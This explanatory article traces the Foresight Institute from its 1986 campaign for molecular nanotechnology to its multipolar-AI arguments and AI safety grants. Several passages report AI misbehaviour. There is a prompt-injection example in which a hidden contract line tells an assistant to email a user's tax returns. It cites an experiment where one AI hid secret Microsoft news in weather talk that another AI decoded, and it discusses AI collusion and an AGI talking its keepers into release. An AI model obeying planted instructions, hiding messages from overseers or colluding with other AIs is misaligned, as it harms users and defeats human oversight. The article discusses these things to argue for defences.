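# Foresight Institute: from nanotechnology to AI safety grants and Existential Hope

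## The founding and the campaign for molecular nanotechnology

The Foresight Institute is an American nonprofit that supports research on emerging technologies. It began as a campaign for molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way to build products by placing molecules exactly where a design requires. Christine Peterson and Eric Drexler founded it in 1986 to prepare society for this technology. Some accounts add a third founder, James C. Bennett, who still helps oversee the institute, though its *About* page names only Peterson and Drexler. Many of the first members came from the L5 Society, which campaigned for settlements in space, and wanted a smaller group focused on nanotechnology. Allison Duettmann now runs Foresight as chief executive from San Francisco. It still works on nanotechnology, along with fields such as AI safety, neurotechnology and longevity, by giving grants, prizes and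 fellowships and holding meetings.

The founding coincided with the publication of Drexler's popular science book *Engines of Creation* in spring 1986. Foresight Institute's *Part I*, the first chapter of its own history, describes the institute's purpose as carrying forward the book's theme of securing the benefits of a family of powerful technologies while avoiding accidents and abuse. Drexler thought that science and engineering both neglected the study of machines that known physics allows but present tools cannot build. He later called this study "exploratory engineering", and much of Foresight's early work was finding an audience for it.

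### The argument of *Engines of Creation*

The book starts from the premise that technology consists of arranging atoms. Sand and computer chips differ in how their atoms are arranged, and so do diseased and healthy tissue. Yet industry, in the words of the later edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0*, still handles atoms "in unruly herds". Drexler wanted to handle them one group at a time. The physicist Richard Feynman had suggested the idea in 1959, and Drexler had outlined a way to do it in a 1981 technical paper. Researchers would redesign proteins, which are already molecular machines, and use them to build better machines. After several generations, this would lead to an "assembler", a molecular machine that could build almost any chemically stable structure, including copies of itself.

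Nobody had built the machine Drexler described, but living cells supplied an existence proof, since a ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, already assembles molecules to order from coded instructions. Drexler also argued that competition will lead companies and armies to push any useful technology towards the limits that physics sets, so one can predict with some confidence what people will eventually build, though not when or at what cost. Most of the book's politics rests on this claim about competition, because if competition drives the technology forward, a local ban only moves the work underground or abroad.

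Self-replication made the idea both attractive and alarming. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reprint the passage in which Drexler worked out the speed. He put the parts of a self-copying assembler, with its small computer, at under 150 million atoms and then assumed a billion, to be safe. At a million atoms per second, a copy takes 1,000 seconds, or about seventeen minutes. A single machine working alone would turn out 36 copies in ten hours. But each copy also copies itself, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds, and ten hours leave time for 36 doublings:

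2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion machines.

If each machine weighs as much as a billion carbon atoms, the 69 billion together weigh little more than a milligram. After thirty more doublings, which take eight hours and twenty minutes, they weigh more than a tonne, and after about 38 hours in all they would outweigh the Earth. The calculation assumes unlimited raw material and energy, and any real colony would run out of both long before then. But it does show that a factory able to copy itself could make almost anything cheaply, and that an escaped one would leave little time to react.

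Drexler argued that cheap, exact manufacturing would bring material abundance, inexpensive access to space, and repair machines that would work inside cells and make ageing optional. He also warned of arms races, new tools of oppression and the "gray goo problem", in which runaway replicators consume the living world. He proposed sealed laboratories for risky experiments, assemblers that could make only approved products, open development by a large consortium, and "fact forums" in which impartial juries would settle technical disputes before politicians acted on them.

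A chapter on thinking machines is part of the same argument. The ability to place atoms at will is of little use without knowing which arrangements are worth having, so Drexler expected AI to take over engineering design. Assemblers would build tiny, very fast computers, and automated engineers running on them could work perhaps a million times faster than human engineers and design better assemblers. He left open whether such machines would be conscious, which did not matter for his purposes.

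### The 1989 conference

Foresight first presented these ideas to a large group of working scientists in October 1989. That July, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle had announced an invitation-only meeting at Stanford for about 150 people (Merkle 1989, *First Foresight Conference on Nanotechnology*). An earthquake struck the Bay Area ten days before the opening, and the organisers moved the sessions to a hotel in Palo Alto.

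According to Foresight Institute's retrospective, *1989*, the 150 guests came from three continents and from employers such as IBM, AT&T Bell Labs, DuPont and the University of Tokyo. Federico Capasso of Bell Labs described transistors a few nanometres across. Tracy Handel of DuPont presented a protein designed from scratch, which was directly relevant to Drexler's proposed route. John Foster of IBM showed images of atoms and a way of pinning single molecules to a surface. Drexler outlined an assembler whose arm would hold its position to within 0.04 nanometres, about a quarter of the length of a carbon–carbon bond.

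The programme also covered the technology's consequences, which few technical meetings did. Merkle spoke on controlling self-replicating systems. Lester Milbrath, a political scientist, asked whether society would be wise enough to use the technology well, and the economist Gordon Tullock assessed its economic effects. Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineer at Dartmouth, argued for open research over classified research, a position Foresight has held ever since.

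Foresight calls this the first comprehensive conference on nanotechnology and "the conference that started a field". The word "comprehensive" matters because Cramer (1989), in *Report on Nanocon 1*, described a nanotechnology conference held in Seattle that February. The Foresight meeting did attract academic attention. MIT Press published the proceedings in 1992, and a reviewer in the *Biophysical Journal* praised them. But corporate and university laboratories had produced the instruments and proteins on show without Foresight's help, and the institute itself traces the later government programmes to such advances, including IBM researchers' arrangement of 35 xenon atoms into the company's logo. It seems fairer to say that Foresight brought these researchers together than that it started the field.

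### The Feynman Prizes

In 1993 Foresight began awarding the Feynman Prize for progress towards building atomically precise products. The first went to Charles Musgrave, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology who had modelled a molecular tool for removing hydrogen atoms. The second, in 1995, went to Nadrian Seeman, who had built cubes and other shapes out of DNA. Since 1997 Foresight has awarded two prizes a year, one for theory and one for experiment, and former winners and other academics do most of the judging.

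Foresight Institute says on its *Feynman Prizes* page that the prizes have a record of recognising important work early. It cites two chemists as evidence. Fraser Stoddart won a Feynman Prize in 2007 and a Nobel Prize in 2016, and David Baker won a Feynman Prize in 2004 and a Nobel Prize in 2024. They are two of the 83 people who shared the 60 Feynman Prizes awarded through 2025.

Baker is a better example of early recognition than Stoddart, who was already a famous chemist in 2007. Foresight honoured Baker and Brian Kuhlman for software that designs proteins, and twenty years later Baker won a Nobel for the same line of work. Stoddart shared his Nobel with Ben Feringa and Jean-Pierre Sauvage. Foresight gave Feringa its prize only in 2025, nine years after the Nobel, and has never given one to Sauvage. Foresight did choose Musgrave when he was unknown, and Seeman, whose DNA structures grew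 into a field of their own. The juries have plainly chosen well, but any panel of competent chemists might have done the same, and nobody has compared Foresight's winners with those of other nanoscience prizes in the same years. Early awards also don't show that the prize helped the winners.

The $250,000 Feynman Grand Prize is meant to encourage development of the assembler itself. Freitas and Merkle date it to November 1995 and name the entrepreneur James Von Ehr and the investor Marc Arnold as its main funders. A winner must build two devices. One is a robotic arm that fits inside a cube 100 nanometres on a side and moves on command to any sequence of positions within a 50-nanometre cube, with an accuracy of about a tenth of a nanometre. The other is a computing device, no more than 50 nanometres in any dimension, that adds any two 8-bit numbers. The winner must also produce 32 copies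 of each, which rules out a single lucky success. Nobody has claimed the prize in the three decades since it was established.

### Rules for machines that did not exist

In February 1999, Foresight and a sister organization, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, held a weekend workshop in Monterey, California, to draft safety guidelines. Drexler, Peterson, Merkle and Bennett took part. The version Foresight published online in 2000 is based on one rule, that an artificial replicator must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment.

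The drafters suggested several ways to build that in. A replicator could depend on an artificial "vitamin" not found in nature, so that an escaped machine would run out of it. It could receive its instructions by broadcast and carry no blueprint of its own. If it did carry one, designers should encrypt it so that any copying error would scramble the whole blueprint. This would keep the machines from evolving, because evolution depends on small errors that leave a machine working.

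The drafters stayed close to the politics of *Engines of Creation*. They wanted to restrict access to the development technology but leave its products unrestricted. They declined to endorse a treaty, reasoning that even a 99.99% effective ban would hand the technology to the remaining 0.01%. Bill Joy, the computer scientist who had asked attendees at the 1989 conference what they would do with a trillion processors, joined a discussion of the draft in May 2000 and proposed that developers carry insurance. His essay in *Wired* a month earlier had gone much further. According to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004), Joy wanted people to refrain from developing such technology altogether.

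By the sixth draft of *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006), the main hazard had become terrorists building replicators on purpose. Jacobstein maintained that manufacturing needs no free-standing replicators. Specialised machines fixed inside a desktop factory could do the work, and a machine removed from its place would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. Against deliberately built replicators, Jacobstein could offer only monitoring and an "immune system" of defensive machines.

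The drafters modeled the Foresight guidelines on those that the US National Institutes of Health issued in the 1970s for recombinant DNA, which even private laboratories followed voluntarily. But biologists were already working with recombinant DNA when they accepted limits on it, whereas no one has yet built a replicator of the kind the Foresight guidelines cover. The Foresight guidelines remain untested because no developer has had to give anything up to comply with them.

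### Drexler against Smalley

The best-known attack on the assembler came from Richard Smalley of Rice University, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Foresight Institute's page for its 1999 conference lists him among the scientists. In September 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were physically impossible. Drexler answered with an open letter in April 2003, and that December *Chemical & Engineering News* (C&EN) printed a four-part exchange between the two. The introduction to C&EN's *Drexler Smalley Debate* refers to Smalley's objections as "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers".

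In his fat-fingers objection, Smalley argued that to steer a chemical reaction, a machine must control the atom it is adding and also the dozen or so atoms around it. Each atom would need its own finger, and because the fingers are also made of atoms, they would not all fit into a space a nanometre wide. His sticky-fingers objection was that an atom that bonds to the finger holding it may not come off.

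Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. In the open letter on Foresight Institute's site, he wrote that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without them, and that an assembler would too. It would hold a reactive molecule by a handle and press the reactive end against the right spot, where the bond would form through ordinary chemistry.

Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, so an assembler that used something like them could make only what water-based chemistry can make. That would exclude steel, silicon crystals and much else on Drexler's list. He also asked where the machine would get its enzymes and how it would repair them. Foresight Institute announced that Smalley "now agrees" that assemblers could use tools like enzymes. That is a generous reading, because he granted the point in order to argue that such tools would limit the assembler to the chemistry of living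 things.

Drexler replied that he had cited the ribosome only to prove that a machine can build molecules under programmed control. His own factories would use no water or enzymes. Conveyors and positioning arms would carry reactive molecules through a vacuum, where they could meet only their intended targets. In his final response, Smalley said this still evaded the difficulty. He argued that pushing two molecules together along a few directions does not make them react as intended, because the surrounding atoms must also move in concert, and he knew of nothing except an enzyme in a liquid that could coordinate that motion.

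The dispute therefore depends on how many reactions work reliably in a vacuum when a machine controls only the position and angle of the parts, which is a question for experiment. Some do work. Foresight's 2009 experimental prize went to three physicists who had moved single atoms with the tip of a force microscope, but that is still very far from an arm that can build nearly any stable structure. Freitas and Merkle add that both of Smalley's objections concern mechanically guided chemistry and don't address self-replication, which he had also declared impossible. The New Atlantis, a magazine sympathetic to Drexler, went further in 2004 and wrote that no one had sustained a scientific case against him. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that an assembler can be built. A National Research Council committee, which reviewed the matter at the request of Congress, concluded in 2006 that no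 one could yet reliably predict the speeds, error rates and range of reactions such systems would reach.

Smalley also believed that talk of runaway nanobots frightened children and endangered public support for real nanotechnology. Drexler thought it more dangerous to tell the public that a powerful technology was impossible, since a rival country might then develop it first.

### The money goes elsewhere

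Public support came mainly through the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal programme set up in 2000. It counted almost any work on structures smaller than 100 nanometres as nanotechnology, and Jacobstein observed that most of chemistry would qualify under this definition. Most of the money went to materials science and very small devices, and hardly any went to molecular manufacturing. Yet The New Atlantis reported that lawmakers who talked about the industrial promise of nanotechnology had Drexler's version in mind. If so, his vision helped win support for the programme, which then left it out.

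Foresight Institute blames scientists' resistance to Drexler's ideas on worry about the dangers, and admits that Drexler raised that worry himself. It says the gray goo in *Engines of Creation* was a major reason many scientists would not take him seriously. George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist who worked on self-assembling molecules, gave a less flattering explanation in MIT Technology Review. He said enthusiasm for the idea had, if anything, fallen as expertise in making small structures grew. The magazine also reported a complaint that Drexler refused to revise his picture of miniature robots. This was partly unfair, because he did abandon the free-floating assembler in favour of the desktop factory, and published the case for the change with Chris Phoenix in 2004, though he kept his central claim that machines can guide chemistry by position alone.

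By then the journalist Ed Regis was describing Drexler in *Wired* as pushed to the margins of the field he had helped to found. Foresight Institute still called him its chairman in December 2003. Its present lists of staff and overseers still include Peterson and Bennett, but not Drexler.

In May 2005 the organisation renamed itself the Foresight Nanotech Institute and turned part of its attention to using existing nanotechnology for clean water, energy and health. It also tried to map a path from present laboratories to atomically precise factories, which critics said was missing. Working with the research organisation Battelle and with money from the Waitt Family Foundation, it gathered several dozen participants, held working meetings at three national laboratories, and released a 198-page roadmap in October 2007. There is little evidence that the roadmap redirected any research. Foresight's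 history mentions one scientist doing directly related work and records that he received a Feynman Prize, which Foresight itself awards.

Foresight Institute returned to its old name in June 2009, a few months after the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall became president. In an essay looking back from the twentieth anniversary of its first conference, it judged that the world had pursued half of the 1989 vision, work at the scale of atoms, but had "sorely neglected" the other half, machines that make more machines. It also described both nanofactories and self-improving AI as systems that produce their own successors. The anniversary conference, in January 2010, paired molecular manufacturing with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most kinds of intellectual work.

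### From assemblers to AI risk

These ideas circulated within a small group. Vetter (1994), in *10/21/94 Foresight Gathering*, counted a little over seventy of the institute's long-term supporters at that year's meeting. AI had been part of their reading since 1986, and when Foresight started a blog, Nanodot, in May 2000, its first post announced "Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a", a paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky on building a general intelligence that could understand and rewrite its own source code. That same year, Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, one of the first organisations to work on the risks of advanced AI. One blog post is weak evidence of influence, but it does show that Foresight's readers were hearing about self-improving AI before there was an organised field to study its dangers.

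In *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson calls Drexler one of his heroes and an inspiration for his own attempt to work out the social consequences of "ems", human minds copied into computers. Hanson admired the engineering in Drexler's 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*, but was much less impressed by Drexler's writing outside physical science.

Drexler himself moved to AI, becoming a senior research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where he worked on AI risk, according to EA Forum's *Eric Drexler* entry. He had some early connection to the field, since Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had chaired his doctoral committee. In Drexler (2018), *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk in London, he argued that people had formed their picture of superintelligence when AI was rudimentary and they had only human thinking to extrapolate from, and that the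 systems built since called for a new one. He proposed Comprehensive AI Services, a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task, including the task of improving AI, with no single agent in charge. He had changed his idea of the assembler in much the same way, replacing the free-living replicator with a factory full of specialised machines.

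## The case for secure and decentralised AI

Drexler preferred many limited systems to one powerful agent long before his work at Oxford. In *Engines of Creation* he suggested that AI systems could control other AI systems, as institutions control other institutions. In 1988 he and the computer scientist Mark Miller published papers on running a computer as a marketplace, where programs would buy and sell storage and processing time instead of waiting for a central scheduler to allocate them. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, reuses a thought experiment from this work. Someone seals a thing in a box and passes problems and rewards through a window. A box of algae and fish will solve very few problems, such as turning light into chemical energy. A box with a person inside will solve more, and one holding an industrial civilisation vastly more. On this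 measure of intelligence, civilisation is already a superintelligence, and nobody had to design its goals.

A marketplace of programs from many writers works only if no program can access another's contents without permission. The idea therefore depended on computer security from the start.

### "Open source"

In late 1997 Foresight held weekly meetings on computer security at its office in Los Altos, California. Peterson (2018) explains in *How I coined the term 'open source'* that Foresight regarded secure software as central to reliable nanotechnology and AI. Free software, whose source code anyone may read and change, looked like a promising way to get it, but newcomers thought "free" referred to the price.

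On 2 February 1998 the programmer Eric Raymond, who was in town to help Netscape release its browser's code, joined a strategy meeting at the office. Peterson came up with "open source software" later that week. She wasn't a programmer and doubted that programmers would accept a new name from her, so Todd Anderson, who worked on the free operating system Linux, deliberately used the term while discussing something else at a meeting on 5 February. A few minutes later another participant used it, apparently without noticing. Only about a tenth of Peterson's notes from that day are about terminology, but by the end of the month Netscape and the publisher O'Reilly & Associates were using the term.

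Raymond confirmed the story in a comment under Peterson's article. Other readers objected that the software company Caldera had announced an "open source code model" for DOS in 1996, so Peterson may not have been the first to combine the words, though her use is the one that caught on. Foresight Institute's *1998* places the coinage at one of the 1997 meetings, some months earlier than Peterson remembers. Peterson gives most of the credit for spreading the term to Raymond and Tim O'Reilly. The term was a contribution, but it did not bring Foresight the secure software it wanted. Nearly twenty years later, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann were still calling the foundations of mainstream computing "insecurable".

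### One ruler or many

They gave that verdict in a 2017 paper for a colloquium on existential risk, the risk of an event that destroys humanity or most of the value its future could hold. They treated cyber attacks as an early and milder form of what artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do. They expected that knowledge of how to build an AGI would spread even if the first one stayed contained, and that some later systems would probe every computer they encountered for weaknesses.

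Their main opponent was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who feared that a single AGI might leap ahead and take control, and so wanted its designers to give it the right goals beforehand. Peterson and colleagues replied that designers with that much control over a system could use it to prevent the takeover, and could release the technology to many parties at once. This reply is too quick, because one team can work on one system's goals, whereas a simultaneous release needs rivals to agree. In their discussion of nanotechnology, they admit that they have no simple answer to a party that finishes early and strikes first. A Foresight workshop on AGI and the great powers, and its 2018 report, covered this rivalry between states.

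Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future* (2022), a 182-page book by Miller, Peterson and Duettmann, makes the full case. The three presented draft chapters to a monthly seminar group, whose first session they called *Intelligent Cooperation Intro*. Duettmann (2024) put a simplified version of the book online and credited its key ideas to Miller, in collaboration with Drexler.

People have never agreed on what a good future is, and artificial minds may want even stranger things, so the authors propose a rule that works without agreement: voluntary cooperation. People usually accept a deal only if they expect to gain from it, so a world that runs on deals tends to move towards changes that help someone and harm nobody. Over thousands of years, prices, property and contracts have let more people deal with one another, and the authors cite falling violence and better health and education as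 signs that this has served people well.

A single ruling AI would end all this, and even the prospect of one could do harm. *Welcome New Players*, the AI chapter of Foresight Institute's book, points out that several states have nuclear weapons, and that any of them might strike first if it believed, even wrongly, that a rival was about to build an AI able to take over the world. If such an AI were built, everything would depend on its goals. Duettmann's *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that an organisation with ultimate power attracts ruthless people who will fight over it, and gives attackers one target instead of many.

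The authors want a multipolar scenario, a future in which many people, organisations and AI systems hold power and none rules the rest. Their model is the US Constitution, which gives each official only the power the job needs and sets institutions against each other. Its drafters accepted slow and inefficient government to avoid tyranny. The authors think AI designers should do the same and concentrate on ruling out the worst outcomes.

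The historical record is a weak basis for the argument because every government and company in it consisted of people and needed people to work, fight or pay taxes, which gave ordinary people some hold over it. Machines that can do all of this themselves would not depend on people in the same way. The authors also overstate how bad a single ruler would be when they say that even the best version of such a takeover should be prevented at all costs. The blogger Peter McCluskey, in Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), replies that he would much rather live under an AI dictator with Vladimir Putin's goals than be dead.

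### Tools for dealing without trust

If AIs and people are to keep one another in check, each needs a way to limit what the others can do to it. The book puts most weight on capability security, a way of building software in which each program can use only the resources it has explicitly been given. On an ordinary computer, a program runs with all the permissions of the person who started it. *Uphold Voluntarism: Digital Defense*, the book's security chapter, compares this to giving a courier the keys to the house to fetch one parcel. Capability security is like handing the courier the parcel instead.

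Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to summarise a contract that contains a hidden line telling any AI that reads it to find the user's tax returns and email them to a stranger. An assistant with access to the user's whole account could do this, so the user's safety depends on the assistant ignoring the line. If the user gives it only a read-only link to the contract and a blank page for the summary, it can't reach the tax returns or send email, even if it tries to obey the line. It could still write a false summary. And if the user also gives it access to email so that it can send the summary to a colleague, it could leak the contract.

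The authors picture the remaining danger as a grid, with programs down the side, resources along the top, and a red square wherever a program can reach a resource. Twenty programs that can each reach 1,000 files make 20,000 red squares, for example, and giving each program only the five files it needs leaves 100. Programmers can then do the same inside each program, and inside its parts. In the authors' illustration each level of trimming removes a ninth of the red, so six levels would roughly halve it:

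(8/9)⁶ ≈ 0.49.

They stress that nobody knows the real quantities. Old software also interrupts the process. Engineers can run it in a sandbox so that it can't harm anything outside, but inside the sandbox it still follows its own loose rules.

Capabilities are only as good as the software that enforces them, so Peterson and colleagues are enthusiastic about seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) with a computer-checkable mathematical proof of its security. A team of professional attackers also reported making no progress towards an exploitable flaw. Peterson and colleagues conclude that such security does not depend on how intelligent the attacker is, so software that is truly secure today would stay secure against an AGI.

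That is right for what the proof covers, but the proof assumes that the chip behaves as designed, and a manufacturer or a spy agency could have built in a trapdoor. The authors describe a way to make trustworthy chips, but it would reduce performance by at least a factor of ten, and they think the industry seldom adopts a security measure that costs even 3% more. The proof is also only about the kernel and doesn't cover the people using the machine. Bostrom had warned that an AGI might talk its keepers into releasing it. In 2017 the authors thought it implausible that people would be that gullible, though in the book they accept that attackers can trick people into giving up capabilities as well as passwords.

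Code can also enforce promises. If Alice and Bob agree to swap work, each can write a program that releases their part when the other's arrives, and read the other's program first. Neither has to trust the other or pay for a lawsuit. But a program carries out what its author wrote, which may not be what anyone meant, and it can't easily check whether the work Bob delivered was any good. In 2016 thieves exploited a known bug in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and took about $60 million. Ethereum's community then created a new version of the network where the theft had not happened. Peterson and colleagues call this a terrible precedent, because it showed that people could overrule the code after the fact.

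Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read. In a scheme from the researcher Andrew Trask, Alice encrypts a neural network and sends it to Bob, who trains it on his own records and sends it back. Alice decrypts it, encrypts it again with a new key and passes it to Carol, who does the same with her records. Bob and Carol keep their records, and neither can steal the network. The network's predictions are also encrypted, so whoever holds the key decides which to release. Encryption protects secrets, but it doesn't show that a prediction is true or harmless, and it gives the keyholder a great deal of power. It also takes a lot of computing power. Duettmann concedes that nobody can yet use it for large AI systems, and suggests starting with medical and financial records, where the law may forbid anything less private.

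### Can anyone secure the software in time?

The plan depends on secure software spreading before machines that can break insecure software. The authors were never confident that it would. Most of the techniques date from the 1960s and 1970s, and the obstacle is a multi-trillion-dollar stock of software built without them. The authors hope for a "genetic takeover", in which secure systems grow alongside the old ones and slowly displace them, as personal computers displaced mainframes. But they expect that after a major breach, companies would mostly spend more on the same methods that had failed.

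Small parts of this takeover have begun. Engineers can already run old Linux software in sealed boxes on top of seL4, and the book reports that recent ARM chips include CHERI, a design that builds capabilities into the hardware. In 2017 the authors wrote that no such project was yet in wide use. Cryptocurrencies also give them hope, because thieves can profit from any flaw, so weak programs fail early and the survivors have withstood real attacks.

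Attackers have moved faster than defenders. Finding a weakness and writing a program to exploit it used to require a skilled person's attention, which limited how many different systems anyone could attack at once. *Uphold Voluntarism: Digital Defense* argues that machines can already remove this limit. It cites a winning system in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, which found unknown vulnerabilities and exploited them on its own. Once an attack program works, using it on one more victim typically takes no extra work.

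The authors argue more convincingly that secure software is possible than that it will arrive in time. seL4 shows that a formally verified kernel can exist, but somebody still has to rebuild the systems of hospitals and electricity companies on such components. The authors always thought adoption was the hard step, and attackers can act before it happens.

### Arguments against many AIs

Even with perfectly secure software, once many people have powerful AI, some might use it to design a pathogen, a danger that Duettmann puts first on her own list of multipolar risks. Peterson and colleagues propose an "active shield", an idea from *Engines of Creation*. Defensive machines would watch for attacks and for faults in one another, and would reveal what they saw to people only when it crossed an agreed tripwire. Peterson and colleagues admit that preventing biological attacks would take about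 as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state does. They also write that the finished shield would maintain "an effective monopoly of force". That sounds a lot like the single ruler they want to avoid, but many parties would have built the shield and none of them could command it alone. That difference may matter a great deal, but only if the underlying software is secure.

McCluskey worries more about collusion. He argues that the US Constitution works because politicians have trouble conspiring with each other, and that AIs may have much less trouble doing so. They could exchange pieces of neural networks, while people have to use words, and could settle in seconds what takes people weeks. He observes that humans cooperate to spay cats, even though cats have done remarkably well at getting humans to feed them and pay for their medical care.

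*Gaming the Future* contains some evidence for his side. It describes an experiment by de Witt and colleagues, who gave an AI bad inside news about Microsoft, told it to keep the news secret, and said it could talk about the weather. When someone asked about investing in Microsoft, the AI answered with a remark about clouds on the horizon, and a second AI worked out what it meant. *Gaming the Future* also expresses hope that AIs will read each other's source code and so make promises they can't break, but it acknowledges that this could let AIs cooperate with each other better than humans can.

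Drexler has proposed having several differently built systems criticise each other's answers, so that any one of them could expose a plot. He also proposes running systems without memory of earlier tasks and telling each one only what its task requires. McCluskey thinks the burden is bearable, but doubts that a typical developer would accept it without widespread concern about collusion. He gives these ideas a 50% chance of providing enough time to find something more stable.

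People could also lose out without any plot. In 2017 the authors expected human skills to end up with little or no economic value, leaving only the owners of capital with anything to trade. They recommended Drexler's "Inheritance Day", on which everyone alive that day would receive an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space, most of it in trust at first. In the book they rely more on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The principle is sound, but it doesn't settle how much the weaker party earns. If an AI can do a day's human work for a cent, nobody will pay a human much more than a cent for it. Inheritance Day deals with this problem better, provided the AIs respect people's property titles. McCluskey sees no obvious reason why all AIs would keep to voluntary interactions, or even agree on what counts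 as voluntary. He asks, for instance, whether the waste heat from a vast population of AIs would count as an involuntary interaction with humans.

Regulators have their own reason to object to decentralised AI, meaning AI whose computing power, data and control lie with many independent owners. Inspectors can watch a few large data centres far more easily than thousands of small ones. *Welcome New Players* suggests that developers could test their models locally against shared standards and send evaluators only the results, which would protect trade secrets. But this works only if developers agree to take part, and the most dangerous ones may not. Duettmann leaves open whether computing power will spread out at all, since large data centres may keep their lead. She claims only that multipolar scenarios deserve more attention than they get, which is easier to accept than the book's stronger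 claim that a single ruler is the worst case.

### The workshops

Foresight has pursued these ideas mainly by bringing together cryptographers, security engineers and AI researchers. It held a technical workshop on the subject in 2022. According to the institute's *2022 Progress Report & 2023 Plans* (2022), Miller spoke there about computational markets, which he and Drexler had worked on in 1988.

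Foresight invited 60 researchers to San Francisco for the second workshop, a two-day meeting in July 2023. Foresight Institute's *2023 Progress Update and Future Plans* (2023) names Jan Leike of the AI company OpenAI, Kipply Chen of its rival Anthropic and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology among them. Working groups took on problems such as hidden backdoors in machine-learning models, collusion among AIs and insecure hardware. Participants could vote for the projects they thought most promising, and the meeting produced seven proposals. Foresight then announced a third workshop for May 2024, with "multipolar scenarios" added to the title.

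The seven proposals did not necessarily become projects. In *Advancing Our Mission in 2024*, an appeal from late 2023, Foresight asked donors to fund working groups so they could continue their proposals after its workshops, which suggests that many had no means of doing so. By then it had launched a prize for usable security in memory of the programmer Norm Hardy. It had also opened its first grant programme for AI safety in August 2023, a month after the San Francisco meeting, with security and multipolar AI among the categories.

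## AI safety grants, fellowships and research hubs

Foresight Institute gave away little money before 2023. Its 2022 tax return, which Siviq's *The Foresight Institute* reproduces, lists $109,058 in grants. In August 2023 it opened a programme through which it expected to give between $1 million and $1.2 million a year to three areas it thought other funders were neglecting. Two of them, AI security and multipolar AI, came directly from *Gaming the Future*. The third was neurotechnology, including whole brain emulation, which is running a detailed model of a particular brain on a computer so that it behaves as that brain would.

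After three months, Foresight Institute reported that it had received more than eighty applications and made three grants. It said fifteen applicants were worth funding, more than its $1 million budget could cover. This is plausible, since its nine research grants to American organisations in 2024 averaged about $83,000, and fifteen grants of that size would cost $1.25 million. But the claim comes from an appeal for donations and depends on Foresight's own judgment of who was worth funding.

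By 2025 Foresight had added a fourth area, the use of AI to automate research and forecasting, and had a much larger budget. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year, and noted that earlier grants had ranged from $10,000 to over $300,000. It excluded general research on AI alignment, which many other funders already support. This is sensible for a small funder, because a few million dollars can have more effect in a field that larger funders ignore. But funders may also ignore a field because they have looked at it and expect little from it, a doubt that matters most for neurotechnology.

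### Why brain emulation counts as AI safety

An emulation would start with the values and habits of the person whose brain it copies, whereas an AI acquires its goals through training, and its makers can't be sure what it has learned. Foresight therefore describes emulations in its 2025 call as "human-like intelligences that are interpretable and alignable". Computers could also run many copies of one person, perhaps faster than a living brain, which might let human minds keep pace with machines. Foresight named the category "Neurotech to Integrate with or Compete Against AGI", where "Integrate with" refers to brain-computer interfaces, which connect a living brain to a machine. Foresight's stated aim in *AI for Safety and Science Nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area* is to improve "humanity's defensive position as AI advances".

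An emulation of a person would not necessarily be safe. Neuroscientists can't infer someone's intentions from their neurons, so an emulation would be interpretable mainly because researchers could pause it, rerun it and inspect every part. People also abuse power, and a million fast copies of a harmless person might do harm.

A full emulation requires researchers to map a brain's wiring, record its activity and simulate both in enough detail. Foresight also funds a shortcut called "lo-fi" emulation, in which researchers train a deep-learning model on recordings of a person's behaviour and brain activity until it responds as the person would. This could arrive much sooner, but the model might match the person only in situations like those recorded. In other situations it would be a neural network with unknown goals, so lo-fi emulation loses much of the appeal of full emulation.

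Work on either route could also speed up AI. Long before anyone copies a whole person, engineers could use what neuroscientists learn about how brains compute. Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025) encourages this by funding "biologically inspired architectures" if they improve alignment, robustness or cooperation with people.

Emulation may also come too late. In November 2023, Foresight Institute wrote that it knew of no comprehensive assessment of the field since the Future of Humanity Institute's 2008 roadmap. At Foresight's first workshop on emulation, also in 2023, thirty researchers were still discussing preliminary experiments to test whether it is feasible. Yet Foresight's criteria favour projects that can show results within one to three years.

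Foresight's answer is to have AI do more of the work, and its newer calls ask for projects that use the most capable AI models to map and simulate brains. This would help, but the same models also speed up AI research, and emulation has to catch up with AI. A better defence is that parts of the work would be worth funding even if nobody ever emulates a human brain. Researchers could use brain recordings to train AI models to behave in ways that suit people better, or apply the methods of neuroscience to the inside of an AI, both of which are ordinary safety research.

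### The hubs in San Francisco and Berlin

In November 2025, Foresight announced in *We are launching new AI Nodes in San Francisco & Berlin* that it would tie its grants to two hubs, called AI Nodes, offering grantees offices, events and computing power. Applicants who wanted only money would now need an exceptional case. Foresight presented the hubs as a response to the concentration of computing power, talent and decisions in a few places.

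Both hubs opened on 1 April 2026, according to *A Node Manager's Diary April and May* by Bradley Royes, who manages the Berlin hub. The Berlin hub shares a building with a centre for responsible-AI start-ups. In its first two months, it held a weekly residents' day with a shared lunch, evening talks and a twelve-hour workshop on building AI agents for research. Naomi Brockwell, a privacy campaigner who works from the San Francisco hub, visited Berlin to teach a class.

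*Today is a big day for Foresight*, by Royes, argues for having a building because people who share a room overhear each other's problems, see each other's whiteboards and know what everyone is stuck on, which a video call can't match. As evidence from the first weeks, Royes describes two visiting researchers who joined a lunch because there were spare sandwiches. By the end of it, they were discussing whether the hub could host their brain-imaging equipment at its July workshop. However, this account comes from the person who runs the hub, and the lunch had produced only a plan.

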